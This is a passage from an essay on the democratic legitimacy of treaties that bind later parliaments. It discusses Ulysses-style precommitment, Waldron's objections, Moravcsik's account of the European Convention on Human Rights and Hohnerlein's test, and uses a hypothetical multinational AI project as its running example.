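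In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, the philosopher János Kis picks out two details that make the Ulysses story persuasive. Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and out of his mind when he begs, so nobody doubts which of his wishes the crew should respect. The crew also use no judgement of their own, since he has told them exactly what to do and when to stop. A treaty would match the story if the parliament that ratified it saw clearly, a later parliament predictably did not, and the foreign partners and tribunals only carried out the first parliament's orders.

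### Rules that make decisions possible

The American political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, begins from Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. He asks how a constitution ratified two centuries ago can have such power over people who never consented to it. As Kis reports his answer, individuals cannot decide anything together until they have an agreed way of deciding. If the losers of every vote could reopen the question of how to vote, no vote would settle anything. A founding generation that makes the procedure hard to change therefore gives later generations an ability to decide together that they would otherwise lack. On this argument, even a people who were always calm would have reason to protect their electoral law from constant revision.

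The best-known critic of this line of thought is the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who replies in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) that Holmes is discussing a different kind of rule. Pre-commitment, in Waldron's sense, prevents one particular act, as the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast did. A rule that parliament decides by majority leaves every policy open, so it is not pre-commitment.

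Terms of the same treaty can fall on different sides of Holmes's distinction. In the hypothetical AI project, his argument supports the rule that the five members decide by majority, because it lets them do together what none could do alone. The clause that keeps Country A in the project until year 12 is closer to a restraint, because it takes one decision away from Country A's voters.

Elster himself later lost confidence in the Ulysses analogy. Ulysses bound himself, but the people who write a constitution mostly bind others, including their opponents in the next legislature and, as Jefferson complained, generations not yet born. To call this self-binding, one has to treat "society" as a single person who persists while its members and majorities change. González-Ricoy counts *Ulysses Unbound* among the works that examine whether the analogy holds, and assumes for his own argument that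 it does.

### Waldron's two objections

Waldron does not deny that crowds panic but, according to Kis, replies that panics are short, so a delay before a law takes effect would be enough. If this is right, fear of a rash decision could justify requiring a year's notice before a state leaves a treaty, but hardly a minimum term of ten years.

His main objections concern cases where nobody has panicked. One is the objection from disagreement: people argue in good faith, for decades, about almost every serious political question. When a later majority rejects an earlier decision, it is usually because the balance of opinion has shifted. In that case, there is no more reason to treat the earlier majority as the people's true self than the later one. A supporter of Country A's treaty who compares the opposition's voters to a man bewitched by Sirens assumes that they are wrong, which is the point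 in dispute.

The objection from independent judgement is that judges are unlike Ulysses's crew, whose order needed no interpretation. Constitutions contain abstract principles, and judges have to decide what these mean in cases that the drafters never imagined. A people that hands such decisions to judges has therefore given up some control over the decisions, whatever it intended. Treaties have the same difficulty. Suppose that in year 9 the AI project's governing board votes to build a second computing centre. Country A's parliament gave no instruction about this when it ratified the treaty, so the board cannot be following parliament's orders in the way the crew followed those of Ulysses.

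### Kis's repairs

Kis accepts that constitutions differ from the Ulysses story in both respects, but points out that elected parliaments do too. Members of parliament are a tiny fraction of the citizens and vote on their own judgement, without binding instructions. A majority of members may support a law that a majority of citizens disagrees with. Rousseau concluded that a people ruled by representatives lives in servitude. Waldron rejects that conclusion, so he also needs to explain how people can hand decisions to others and still govern themselves. Kis proposes an explanation meant to cover both parliaments and courts.

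Kis answers the objection from disagreement by comparing procedures instead of contrasting a clear mind with a clouded one. People who disagree about particular laws may still have good evidence that one way of making laws is more likely than another to produce correct decisions. Kis calls this difference in reliability an epistemic asymmetry. Where it exists, people have reason to commit themselves to the better procedure, even though it will sometimes produce laws they think mistaken.

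Kis's main example compares parliaments with direct popular votes. A theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet seems to favour popular votes. If each voter is independently more likely than not to choose the better of two options, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Kis replies that each voter's accuracy depends on the size of the electorate. Studying a question takes as much effort in a large electorate as in a small one, but a single vote has almost no chance of deciding the outcome, so most people sensibly learn less. If their errors also lean in the same direction, adding voters can make the majority less reliable. With 10,001 voters who are each right 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Members of parliament,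 by contrast, have paid time to study public questions, access to experts and a realistic chance of changing the result.

Kis answers the objection from independent judgement by replacing advance instructions with later control. Voters cannot tell members of parliament how to vote, but they can remove them at the next election. They cannot remove judges this way, and Kis thinks this independence is useful. Even well-meaning politicians sometimes defer to beliefs they have good reason to think mistaken, because they fear that losing the election would do more harm. When such a decision violates someone's rights, judges can hear the victim's case without fearing an election. Judges are still subject to control, because parliament can pass a revised law and send the argument back to the court, or build a coalition large enough to amend the constitution. Kis wants amendment to be difficult but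 achievable by a broad and lasting coalition.

Kis opens his article with international human rights courts and hopes that his defence will extend to them, but he works it out only for domestic courts. The condition of control makes the extension difficult, because even a very broad domestic coalition cannot amend a treaty without the consent of the other parties. Withdrawal is the remaining means of control, so by Kis's standard a treaty that gives power to an international body needs a way to withdraw that a broad and lasting majority could use in practice.

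### Binding a rival party

Kis deliberately assumes throughout that citizens and officials are public-spirited, to show that even people with good motives have reason to bind themselves. This assumption leaves out the government that signs a treaty because it expects to lose the next election. His repairs still work between rival parties when the commitment sets up a procedure that restrains whoever is in office. An independent court, for example, protects the opposition's supporters now and the government's supporters once it loses power, so both parties could want one without knowing who will win.

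The repairs fail when a commitment settles the content of a disputed policy. Country A's voters elect the parliament of year 8 under the same rules as the parliament that approved the AI treaty, and by then they have seen what the project costs and what it has produced. The later parliament is better informed, and nothing makes the earlier one's decision more likely to be correct. The first government might answer that electoral pressure will distort its successor's judgement, but the first government faced elections too and may have signed because the announcement would be popular.

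Kis's theory gives the losing side another complaint. He says that a citizen may reasonably suspect bias if the majority uses an inferior procedure to pass something that a better one would have stopped. Country A's opposition could make this complaint about a narrow vote that fixed the policy for twelve years, if the government could have held a second vote after an election but avoided it.

González-Ricoy asks what makes a commitment democratic. He starts from another argument of Waldron's, that a democratic vote cannot make its result democratic. A people could vote to disenfranchise some citizens or install a dictator. Even if democratic principles gave some reason to respect the vote, the resulting system would still be a dictatorship. González-Ricoy thinks Waldron is right about political rights such as the vote and free speech, which are democratic because of their content. An electoral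 law can be democratic even if an occupying power imposed it. But content cannot settle whether a commitment to privacy, reproductive or environmental rights is democratic, because these rights do not determine how a country is governed. Such a commitment is democratic if people adopted it by democratic means.

The distinction applies well to treaties. A treaty that protects free elections has a democratic defence in its content, because it keeps the next majority's choice open. A drug convention or an AI project lacks that defence, so its democratic legitimacy depends on how the state approved it. The theorists whom González-Ricoy discusses set a high standard for approval. The American law professor Bruce Ackerman reserves higher authority for decisions that citizens reach after deep engagement, long discussion and wide agreement. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin cited a 1986 poll in which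 71% of British people thought a bill of rights would improve their democracy, but he still wanted that support to survive an intense public debate. By either standard, a vote of 52 to 48 gives weak authority for a twelve-year commitment.

### A lapse or a disagreement

The Ulysses story still fits commitments to what economists call time-inconsistent plans, which a government favours in advance but drops when the cost falls due, even though it has learned nothing new and its values are the same. Suppose a policy costs 10 in the year when a government carries it out and returns 15 some years later, and every government counts anything in the future at half its value. While the policy is still a plan, the cost counts as 5 and the return as 7.5, so the plan looks worthwhile. When the cost falls due, it counts in full, so the government compares 10 with 7.5 and drops the plan. A treaty that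 holds the government to the plan enforces the government's own earlier judgement against a lapse.

If another party wins the election and thinks the return is worth only 8, it will compare 10 with 4 when the cost falls due, and refuse. It would also have refused in advance, when the comparison was 5 against 4, and it would refuse even if it gave the future full weight, because 8 is less than 10. The treaty therefore has no lapse to correct, and binding this party only imposes the first government's opinion of what the policy is worth.

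| Value that the next government puts on the return | Its choice in advance | Its choice when the cost is due | Effect of a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Refuse (5 against 4) | Refuse (10 against 4) | Imposes the first government's view |
| 15 | Accept (5 against 7.5) | Refuse (10 against 7.5) | Corrects a lapse |
| 25 | Accept (5 against 12.5) | Accept (10 against 12.5) | None |

With these weights, a treaty corrects a lapse only if the next government values the return at between 10 and 20. The governments in the first and second rows both refuse to pay when the bill arrives, so an observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell them apart. A government can therefore easily describe its opponents' disagreement as weakness of will. Better evidence is what the opponents wanted while the cost was still distant. In Country A, they voted against the treaty in year 0, when most of the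 contributions were years away, which suggests that they never thought the project was worth its price.

The lapse may also happen at the signing. In the reverse example, a treaty brings a benefit of 10 now and a loss of 15 later. A government that gives the future half weight compares 10 with 7.5 and signs. It would have rejected the same treaty as a plan for some later date, because both figures would then be halved, to 5 and 7.5. Here the first government gave in to temptation, and the entrenched treaty leaves its successors with the loss. The Ulysses story doesn't cover this case, because in it the earlier decision is always the sober one.

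A notice period can sometimes prevent a lapse while still allowing a government that disagrees with the commitment to leave. Suppose that a state may leave at any time on two years' notice and must keep paying until then. A government that gives notice saves no money for two years, so both the cost and the return of staying lie in the future. A government that values the return at 15 compares a cost of 5 with a return of 7.5 and stays, while one that values it at 8 compares 5 with 4 and leaves. A ten-year minimum term would have kept both in. The notice period has this effect only if the government honours it and gains little immediate popularity from announcing that it is leaving.

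### Tying one's own hands and tying an opponent's

The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik made a similar distinction in a 2016 blog post, quoted in niepelt.ch's *Good and Bad International Commitments*. Rodrik approves when a government that wants free trade or a balanced budget, but knows it will give in to pressure over time, joins an international organisation so that it can tell lobbyists "sorry, the WTO or the IMF will not let me do it". (The World Trade Organization sets conditions on trade, and the International Monetary Fund sets conditions on loans.) He thinks a commitment has much less democratic legitimacy when a government uses it to restrict its present or future opponents, because the next government's ideas may be better or worse and the commitment favours one set of interests over another.

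These correspond to the second and first rows of the table. But Rodrik's example of free trade is less straightforward than he suggests. A government that believes in low tariffs but gives way to each industry that complains has a problem of self-control. A party that campaigns for permanent tariffs and wins has no such problem, yet the same WTO rule restrains both. A treaty can therefore help one government keep to its own policy and prevent the next from carrying out the policy it was elected on. Its legitimacy may weaken when the opposition takes office, even though its text stays the same.

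Rodrik's post was part of an argument with Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the Financial Times, who had written that countries exercise self-determination when they negotiate rules together. Rodrik answered that a rule does not become democratically legitimate just because an elected government accepted it, and he too complained that parliaments give trade agreements little scrutiny. The economist Brad DeLong, who excerpted the post in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, was more sympathetic to Sandbu and found Rodrik's argument too abstract. DeLong wanted to know in each case what a country gains from its partners' promises and what it loses by making its own.

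The American legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, in *Locking in Democracy*, explains why treaties appeal to politicians with either purpose. All politicians struggle to make believable promises, because they may change their minds or lose office. International law can help in three ways. Foreign monitors can tell voters whether a government is keeping its word, as the scientific body of the whaling convention does for environmental groups. A treaty can make a breach expensive, for example by letting foreign investors claim compensation. Or a government can hand a decision to an outsider, as Argentina did when it tied the peso to the US dollar, leaving its monetary policy largely to the American central bank.

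Such promises can reassure people at home as well as abroad. After the First World War, new states in eastern Europe signed treaties to protect their ethnic minorities. Ginsburg suggests that the treaties made these minorities less likely to resist the new governments, because a treaty was more credible than a domestic law that the national majority could repeal. This differs from a party entrenching its own programme, because the treaties protected people who had good reason to expect to be outvoted most of the time.

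Ginsburg also acknowledges that a party unsure of staying in power may want to turn its policies into treaties, which makes its promises more valuable to its supporters. He suggests that the lack of democratic control over international bodies may be good where it helps entrench policies that voters once approved. But he warns that international officials may pursue their own interests. Unexpected events also accumulate, so after some years the gains from an agreement may be distributed quite differently from what its members expected. He cites research by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who argues that states facing such uncertainty may prefer short agreements that they can renegotiate.

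### The European Convention on Human Rights

The best-known evidence that governments use treaties to bind their successors comes from the origins of the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments negotiated it in 1949 and 1950, and it has been in force since 1953. It protects civil and political rights, and people can now take their own governments to an international court for violating those rights. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Andrew Moravcsik asks why any government would create a court whose purpose is to restrict it.

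He compares three explanations. If powerful states impose human rights on weaker ones, or if committed democracies spread their ideals, then long-established democracies such as Britain should have led the campaign for a strong court. If governments use treaties to protect democracy from future opponents at home, new democracies should have led it, because they had the most to fear. Stable democracies would have gained little and might have seen their own laws struck down, and dictatorships would have opposed the court.

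Moravcsik tested this by recording whether each government wanted compulsory enforcement. He counted a government as a supporter only if it wanted both the authority of the court and the right of individuals to bring complaints to be compulsory.

| Record of democracy by 1950 | Wanted both to be compulsory | Opposed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous since before 1920 | Belgium | Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
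| Established between 1920 and 1950 | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Not yet stable | None | Greece, Turkey |

All six new democracies supported binding enforcement, and among the rest only Belgium did, after first hesitating. If a country's democratic record had made no difference, the chance that all six would be among the seven supporters would be about 1 in 700. That figure somewhat exaggerates the certainty, because the governments negotiated with one another and Moravcsik drew the categories himself. He also checked other explanations and found none that matched the pattern. For instance, colonial powers were on both sides, and so were countries Germany had invaded.

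The debates support his account too. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the Convention's main French advocate, named fascism, Hitlerism and communism as the threats it should guard against. Italian and German representatives also presented the Convention as protection against a return of tyranny. British officials saw no comparable danger at home. A Foreign Office legal adviser was "dead against anything like an international court" that individuals could use, and a ministerial brief expressed concern about complaints from "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type". Britain succeeded in making both forms of enforcement optional. Its ministers foresaw that a later government might feel forced to accept the court, and they also sought a right to withdraw on six months' notice.

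The evidence about governments' motives is weaker than the evidence about their positions. Moravcsik had confidential government records only for Britain, which opposed binding enforcement, so his account of what the new democracies wanted relies mainly on what their representatives said in public. Even if these governments wanted the Convention to lock in democracy, it may not have done so. The Convention applied to Greece and Turkey, and both later fell back into dictatorship, though neither had wanted the strong form of enforcement. Moravcsik adds that his theory cannot fully explain why the Convention grew stronger over the following decades, when democracy in western Europe was becoming more secure.

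The new democracies used the Convention to bind rivals, including communist parties with millions of voters, so it hardly resembles Ulysses binding himself. A better defence is the one González-Ricoy gives for political rights. The Convention restrained parties that might have abolished elections, and so protected later voters' power to change their government. The drafters also kept it from settling ordinary disputes between left and right. Social Democrats made sure it would not prevent state intervention in the economy, and Christian Democrats made sure it protected family, educational and religious choices.

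Rulers can also use the same technique for much worse ends, relying on foreign partners to strengthen themselves against domestic opponents. Moravcsik points to the Holy Alliance, through which nineteenth-century monarchs cooperated against liberalism and nationalism, and to the communist governments of eastern Europe that joined the Warsaw Pact partly out of fear for their position at home. If locking in a policy effectively were enough to make a treaty legitimate, these arrangements would be legitimate too.

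Later research supports part of Moravcsik's theory and narrows it. Ginsburg found that the constitutions of new democracies tend to be more open to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, and to have treaty procedures that suit pre-commitment. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, tested the theory on many more human rights treaties and organisations. They rated each one by how precise its rules were, how firmly it bound its members and how much authority it gave to outside bodies. States in transition to democracy were more likely than others to join the demanding institutions, while all types of government readily joined the undemanding ones. This suggests that signing a human rights treaty is weak evidence of a government's intentions unless the treaty is demanding.

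Hafner-Burton and her co-authors also doubt that locking in reform is the only motive. A new government may join a demanding institution to show its citizens and foreign investors that it is serious about reform, or because richer democracies offer aid or membership of other organisations in return. The European Union, for example, all but requires candidates to enter various human rights treaties before it admits them. The study has no direct measure of these motives, and all of them predict the same pattern of membership. A government that accepts a human rights court in order to enter the European Union may not fear its own future choices at all.

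## What is owed to partner states and people abroad

A treaty is a promise to other states, unlike a constitution, which the people of a country can all agree to change without breaking a promise to anyone else. Treaty partners could complain of a breach even if every voter in the country had turned against the treaty. The analogy with Ulysses leaves out this obligation to others, since he had his crew tie him to the mast for his own benefit. One argument for holding later voters to a treaty concerns partners who acted on the promise, and another concerns anyone abroad who has to live with what the country decides.

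### Partners who relied on the promise

The simplest account of why a promise passes to later voters treats the government as their agent. *Do states have a moral obligation to obey international law?* sets out this view, in which citizens inherit a duty to keep the promises their government makes for them and fulfil it by pressuring later governments. But an agent binds only the people it acts for, so the consent claim is an objection to this account too.

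The philosopher Janna Thompson offers a way round this difficulty. In *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity*, she describes a nation as its citizens often see it, a society whose generations have obligations to one another and whose governments make agreements that later generations are supposed to honour. Some promises end with the person who made them, as marriage vows do, but loans and treaties usually do not. Voters who expect their own treaties to outlast them therefore have reason to honour the ones they inherit. This argument relies on consistency, so it has little force against someone who would rather no government made long treaties at all.

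The partners have a stronger claim based on their reliance, because that claim depends on what they lost rather than on how citizens think of their nation. Suppose one partner in Country A's AI project closes its own research programme and spends 3 billion euros on specialised equipment for the project, expecting results worth 5 billion. Country A then leaves without warning, the project collapses, and the partner can resell the equipment for only 1 billion. The partner is 2 billion worse off than if Country A had made no promise, and this loss is the same whichever party governs Country A.

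A payment of 2 billion would cover that loss. The partner might ask for 4 billion, to cover the 2 billion it expected to gain as well, but the extra money would compensate it for a disappointed hope rather than for anything it gave up. Notice can prevent some of the loss at less expense. If Country A had announced its departure when the partner had spent only 2 billion and could still have sold the equipment for 1 billion, the loss would have been 1 billion. Neither compensation nor notice requires Country A to remain a member.

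Money does not always repair the damage. The partner's researchers may have taken other jobs, and if it needs four years to assemble a new team, four years' notice may help it more than money. A state that gave up weapons in return for a guarantee of protection is even worse off if the guarantee is withdrawn, because it may be attacked before it can rearm. In such cases, reliance can justify holding a country to its promise for as long as its partners need to make other arrangements.

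Treaty law is stricter than this argument, since Hungary's offer of compensation did not release it from the Danube treaty. Trade law can be more flexible, at least in one account of a World Trade Organization ruling on genetically modified food. *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, 2009) says the ruling lets European voters keep refusing such food without scientific evidence that it is unsafe, provided they compensate the countries whose exports they shut out.

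Reliance also cannot determine how long a treaty ought to last. Partners may reasonably count on the treaty's terms and no more. If those terms allow withdrawal on one year's notice, partners have little to complain of when a member does so, however much they have spent. Reliance is therefore a reason to keep to the exit terms a state has accepted, but the choice of those terms needs a separate defence. Otherwise a government that feared losing the next election could urge its partners to spend quickly, then cite their spending as the reason its successor must stay.

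### People abroad who have no vote

The second argument applies even when a state has promised nothing. If a town votes to let a factory discharge waste into a river, people downstream in the next country drink the water but had no say in the decision. Lawrence and Reder (2025) argue in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations* that most theories of democracy contain the all-affected principle, which requires that people affected by a decision have a role in making it. They want to extend the principle to people not yet born (see the next section). If the principle is right, a majority that wants to leave a river pollution treaty is only part of the group that ought to be heard.

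Treaties can give people abroad a say in decisions that affect them. When two states agree on limits for a shared river, each gives up some freedom at home and gains some influence over what the other does. Keohane and his co-authors regard this exchange as an extension of democratic control, since voters gain influence over other states' policies that affect them. Leaving a treaty therefore differs from repealing a statute, because when the upstream state regains its freedom, people downstream lose their influence over what it does.

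The all-affected principle is much less helpful on how to organise the decision. Suppose the factory would bring each of the 10 million people in the upstream state a benefit worth 100 euros and cost each of the 40 million people in the downstream state 10 euros. If everyone has one vote, the factory is rejected by 40 million votes to 10 million. If votes are weighted by what each person stands to gain or lose, it is approved by 1,000 million to 400 million. If each state has one vote, the result is a tie. All three procedures give every affected person a role, so the principle does not determine which one to use.

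It is also hard to identify the affected people before a decision is made. A vote on where to build a dam affects one valley or another depending on its outcome, so who should vote depends on the result. Giving a vote to everyone whom any of the options might affect avoids this circularity, but people would then have a vote on a great many decisions all over the world.

The principle does not always favour keeping a treaty. An AI project with five member states might affect billions of people in other countries, who had no more say in the treaty than Country A's later voters did. If the project harmed them, their interests would be a reason for Country A to leave.

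A more modest version asks a country only to consider people abroad, by consulting them and giving them reasons but not necessarily votes. This is easier to defend, but it limits a later majority less, because that majority can consider the neighbours' interests carefully and still withdraw. Some lawyers go further and defend the rights of foreign firms under European Union law as a substitute for the vote those firms lack. Hohnerlein (2022) rejects that defence in *Treaty rigidity and domestic democracy*, because better indirect representation of foreigners cannot make up for what citizens lose when fewer decisions are left to their own democratic process.

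### When a treaty may restrict later laws

Jakob Hohnerlein, a German constitutional lawyer, proposes a test for when a treaty may restrict later parliaments. He starts from the view that an earlier parliament's consent is not enough to justify the restriction. Under his test, the treaty must also serve a legitimate aim beyond keeping a policy in place. Governments in several countries may share a domestic policy and want to protect it from their successors, but in his view their agreement does not give any of them a good reason to do so.

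Hohnerlein accepts two groups of aims. Treaties in the first group serve a purpose similar to a constitution's. They protect individual rights and free elections, or prevent one state from undermining democracy in another. Human rights treaties are the obvious example. The United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force also belongs here, because a people under threat of invasion cannot govern itself freely. He adds a 2017 convention against corporate tax avoidance, because a parliament's decision to tax company profits has little effect if a neighbouring state's laws help companies shift those profits out of reach.

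Treaties in the second group solve collective action problems, which states cannot handle well separately. Pollution crosses borders, and governments competing for investment may weaken standards that each of them would rather keep. A common market is a benefit no state can create alone. Hohnerlein also includes biodiversity, reasoning that people value species in other countries even when losing them would have no practical effect at home.

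An alternative would be to keep certain subjects out of treaties. In its judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Constitutional Court named several fields as especially sensitive for national democracy, including criminal law, taxes, social security and schools. Hohnerlein thinks such a list would work badly for treaties in general. It would rule out a treaty right to a fair trial, because that concerns criminal law, yet place no limit on treaties on any other subject. The American judge Clarence Thomas came closer to Hohnerlein's approach in a case about a woman convicted, under a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, of trying to poison her neighbour. Thomas argued that the treaty power covers dealings with other nations and does not extend to "purely domestic affairs". That rule would be hard to reconcile with human rights treaties, which mostly concern how a state treats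 its own people.

Hohnerlein applies his test to particular obligations as well as to whole treaties. The drug conventions' ban on growing cannabis for one's own use would probably fail it. He suggests that states that want a legal market could agree among themselves to modify the conventions, if they try to keep that market separate from countries that maintain the ban. On this reading, Canada would owe its treaty partners an effort to keep its cannabis out of their territory, but not a particular policy for Canadians.

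The test is weak because "international concern" can be interpreted very broadly. If concern about rare frogs in another country counts, it is not obvious why concern about drug addiction there should not, and the preamble to the 1961 convention calls addiction a danger to mankind. Hohnerlein would have judges leave politicians considerable discretion and step in only when an obligation has no plausible connection to an international concern. Courts would therefore catch only the clearest abuses. The test may be more useful in a ratification debate, where the opposition can ask a minister what other countries would lose if a later parliament changed the policy.

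Nzelibe (2011) argues in *Strategic Globalization* that parties of both left and right are tempted to use treaties against their rivals, the practice Rodrik objected to. A right-leaning government may like a trade agreement partly because it will make it harder for a left-leaning successor to reward trade unions with tariffs. Left-leaning governments have a similar reason to like human rights treaties that strengthen their own supporters. Nzelibe does not claim that this is the main motive for most treaties, and Hohnerlein would not object to this motive as long as the treaty also serves an international purpose, such as opening foreign markets.

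Nzelibe's account also gives governments a practical reason for restraint. Hostile successors often undermine such commitments, sometimes by carrying them out half-heartedly rather than leaving them. A treaty that divides the parties usually lasts only if it benefits some part of the opposition. When the United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, labour unions in the Democratic Party opposed it, but side agreements helped other Democratic constituencies and the party's pro-business wing was growing. President Truman's supporters had no comparable way to win Republican and Southern Democratic support for human rights treaties after the Second World War, and those treaties failed.

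### Why the two groups need different exit rights

A state that leaves a human rights treaty removes a protection from the people it governs, rather than giving up a joint policy as it would by leaving a shared market. The government most eager to leave may be one that plans to silence its critics, so an easy exit would defeat the treaty's purpose. Hohnerlein therefore thinks such a treaty can omit a withdrawal clause if its members have realistic ways to reform it. He also finds it plausible for a national constitution to treat withdrawal as a constitutional amendment, which usually needs more than a simple majority.

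Treaties for cooperation depend more on political choice. Voters may reasonably decide differently at different times whether to join a free trade area, and on what terms. Hohnerlein wants these treaties to include a way to reform them and a right to leave, at least after a certain period. The two can partly replace each other, so the easier it is for members to amend a treaty, and the more people take part in the process, the longer it may bind them. Climate agreements are a partial exception, because a state that causes serious harm abroad may have a legal duty to cooperate in some form even if it leaves a particular agreement.

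| Obligation | Reason to restrict later parliaments | Exit right that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hold free elections | Protects later voters' own power to choose | None, if members can realistically reform the treaty |
| Keep a common market open | Creates a benefit no member could create alone | Withdrawal after a certain period |
| Limit greenhouse gas emissions | Prevents harm to people in other countries | Withdrawal, perhaps with a continuing duty to cooperate |
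| Punish people who grow cannabis for themselves | No clear international reason | The treaty should leave the matter to each parliament |

The first row depends heavily on its condition. Most human rights treaties are hard to amend, and international courts can extend their meaning in ways that no member's voters foresaw. Where reform is blocked in practice, there is a good case for the last-resort right to withdraw that Hohnerlein mentions as a possibility. Requiring a demanding domestic procedure to use that right would be better than allowing no exit, because it would slow a government bent on repression but still let a broad majority that objects to the court's rulings withdraw eventually. Country A's AI project belongs with the common market, so under the test it may bind members for some years, but the test gives no reason to bind them indefinitely.

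### Can international institutions improve democracy at home?

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue that membership of international institutions can make even a well-functioning democracy more democratic. They define democracy as the ability of the people as a whole to govern itself, after due reflection and over the long run. National courts and central banks already restrict elected majorities to support this ability, and international bodies can sometimes do the same. In their view, critics compare real international institutions with idealised domestic ones and treat direct popular participation as the whole of democracy.

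Trade is their main example. A tariff on sugar may earn a few producers a great deal while costing each consumer very little, so the producers lobby for it and consumers barely notice. Such lobbying led to the record tariffs of the US Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. From 1934 the president could negotiate reciprocal cuts. Exporters could now gain access to a foreign market only if their own country lowered its tariffs, so they began to lobby against the protected industries. Postwar trade agreements extended this system to many countries and later added a court-like body to settle disputes.

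They see similar gains for rights and public debate. The European Court of Human Rights had issued more than 8,000 judgments by the time they wrote, and the person complaining had won in 80% of them. International scientific assessments helped governments agree to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they also describe a clear failure. After the September 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council required states to freeze the assets of suspected supporters of terrorism, whom a committee named in closed proceedings. About 450 people and institutions in Europe had their assets frozen without the safeguards normally given to an accused person.

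The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi disputed the argument in the same journal. In *Multilateralism and Democracy* (2011), they accept that international organisations can make people better off but deny that this makes their governments more democratic. They argue that democracy is distinguished by its procedure for responding to the popular will, and a policy can be good for the public without having come from that procedure.

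Gartzke and Naoi also doubt that special interests influence only national governments. Research they cite found that American legislators' votes on funding the International Monetary Fund followed campaign contributions from banks, and that private lenders influenced the conditions the Fund attached to its loans. Other studies found that governments used foreign aid to buy votes at the United Nations and in the International Whaling Commission. Gartzke and Naoi think the problem grows with an organisation's power. An organisation can correct a national government only if its aims differ from the government's, and the more its decisions matter at home, the more domestic groups will spend on influencing or obstructing it.

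They also read the trade cases differently. The 1934 act was an American statute that authorised bilateral agreements, so it did not begin as multilateral cooperation. It was meant to strengthen exporters, and consumers benefited only later. They see the ruling on genetically modified food as a victory for well-funded American farm exporters over European consumers.

Replying to Gartzke and Naoi in *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2011) point out that their critics misquoted them. They had written that popular participation is only one democratic value among several, and their critics replaced "popular participation" with "representation". The difference matters because less direct participation can sometimes make a government more representative, for instance by stopping a small lobby from deciding policy. They add that exporters who lobby for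 lower tariffs are not a faction in Madison's sense if what they want also serves the community. They concede that international bodies create winners and losers and so attract pressure from special interests, and they call this their critics' most important point. They think researchers should study whether such bodies are easier to capture than national governments one policy area at a time. Elsig, in *The democratizing effects of multilateral organizations*, took up that task for the World Trade Organization, critically assessing their framework and proposing ways to test its claims.

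Keohane and his co-authors have the stronger conceptual argument, since few people think a country becomes less democratic whenever a court protects a minority. But Gartzke and Naoi's doubts about capture remain largely unanswered, because examples on either side cannot show how often international bodies weaken special interests rather than serve them.

The 2009 article places a limit on its own claim, and this limit is its most important point for a majority that wants to leave a treaty. It says an international institution may correct a majority that is badly informed, disregards rights or does not fairly represent the people, but that it would be undemocratic for one to override "repeated demonstrations of informed, rights-regarding, fairly represented popular will". The article argues that American membership of the World Trade Organization meets this standard, because Congress approved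 it in 1994 and Robert Dole, whom it describes as an opponent, lost the 1996 presidential election. Dole's defeat is weak evidence, since few Americans can have chosen a president mainly for his views on trade tribunals. But the standard gives considerable weight to repeated election victories by a party that campaigns openly on leaving a treaty.

Their defence also depends on states being able to leave. They argue that international institutions are weak compared with most democratic states, that governments can in extreme cases refuse to comply or withdraw, and that this dependence on governments keeps the institutions accountable to voters. A treaty with a long minimum term and no early exit removes part of this safeguard. Their argument therefore supports joining institutions that restrain a country's day-to-day politics, but gives much less support to making those institutions hard to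 leave.

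## Whether catastrophic stakes justify binding

Keohane and his co-authors would let a well-informed majority that keeps winning elections take its country out of a treaty. Their standard depends on elections continuing. Some decisions could do so much damage that later voters would have little left to decide, and people who worry about climate change or advanced AI often argue that no majority should be free to make them. If they are right, entrenchment, which normally restricts the power of later voters, can also protect it.

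### From irreversible harm to a limit on majorities

The argument has five steps:

1. Some harms cannot be undone, whatever later voters want.
2. A few of these harms would end or cripple self-government, for instance by killing much of the population or by giving control to someone whom voters cannot remove.
3. A majority's right to rule comes from citizens' equal say in making and revising decisions, so it cannot include a right to take that say away from the people who come later.
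4. A treaty that stops a majority from imposing such a harm removes only a power that the majority never rightfully had.
5. The treaty therefore protects democracy, even if most voters want to leave it.

The third step uses the revision claim to defend binding. That claim condemns decisions that a later majority cannot change, and an irreversible catastrophe is the extreme case. Lawrence and Reder's version of the all-affected principle supports a similar conclusion, since people not yet born may suffer most from a decision and have no vote on it. Emmelhainz, in *Intergenerational Legitimacy*, goes further and argues that political decisions are at least partly illegitimate if they do not consider effects on future generations. That standard would make many ordinary budgets suspect, so the case for binding a majority needs a narrower one.

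The second step limits the argument to harms that would damage people's means of governing themselves. A dam can destroy a valley for good, but later voters still have their parliament and courts, and can decide what to do about the dam. The argument therefore gives no support to most trade agreements and little to most environmental ones.

### Trustees of the democratic process

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) defends the third step in detail in *Representing Future Generations*. (He is not related to the argument about inherited promises discussed earlier, which is Janna Thompson's.) He argues that democracies favour the present for four reasons. People prefer benefits now to benefits later. Elections rest partly on the idea that each person is the best judge of how a law affects her, and people who will feel the effects in a century cannot judge anything yet. Politicians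 hold office for a few years and want results within that time. Older voters are numerous, and they win pensions and health care on terms that younger taxpayers cannot expect for themselves.

Dennis Thompson calls this bias presentism and sees some good in it, because a government that answers to living voters is less likely to sacrifice them to a utopian or religious vision of the future. But he rejects the usual excuses for neglecting later generations. They may well be richer and know more, but that would hardly compensate them for a ruined atmosphere. Damage to political institutions can last just as long, because democracy depends on customs that develop slowly, and citizens who lose confidence in democracy may never regain it.

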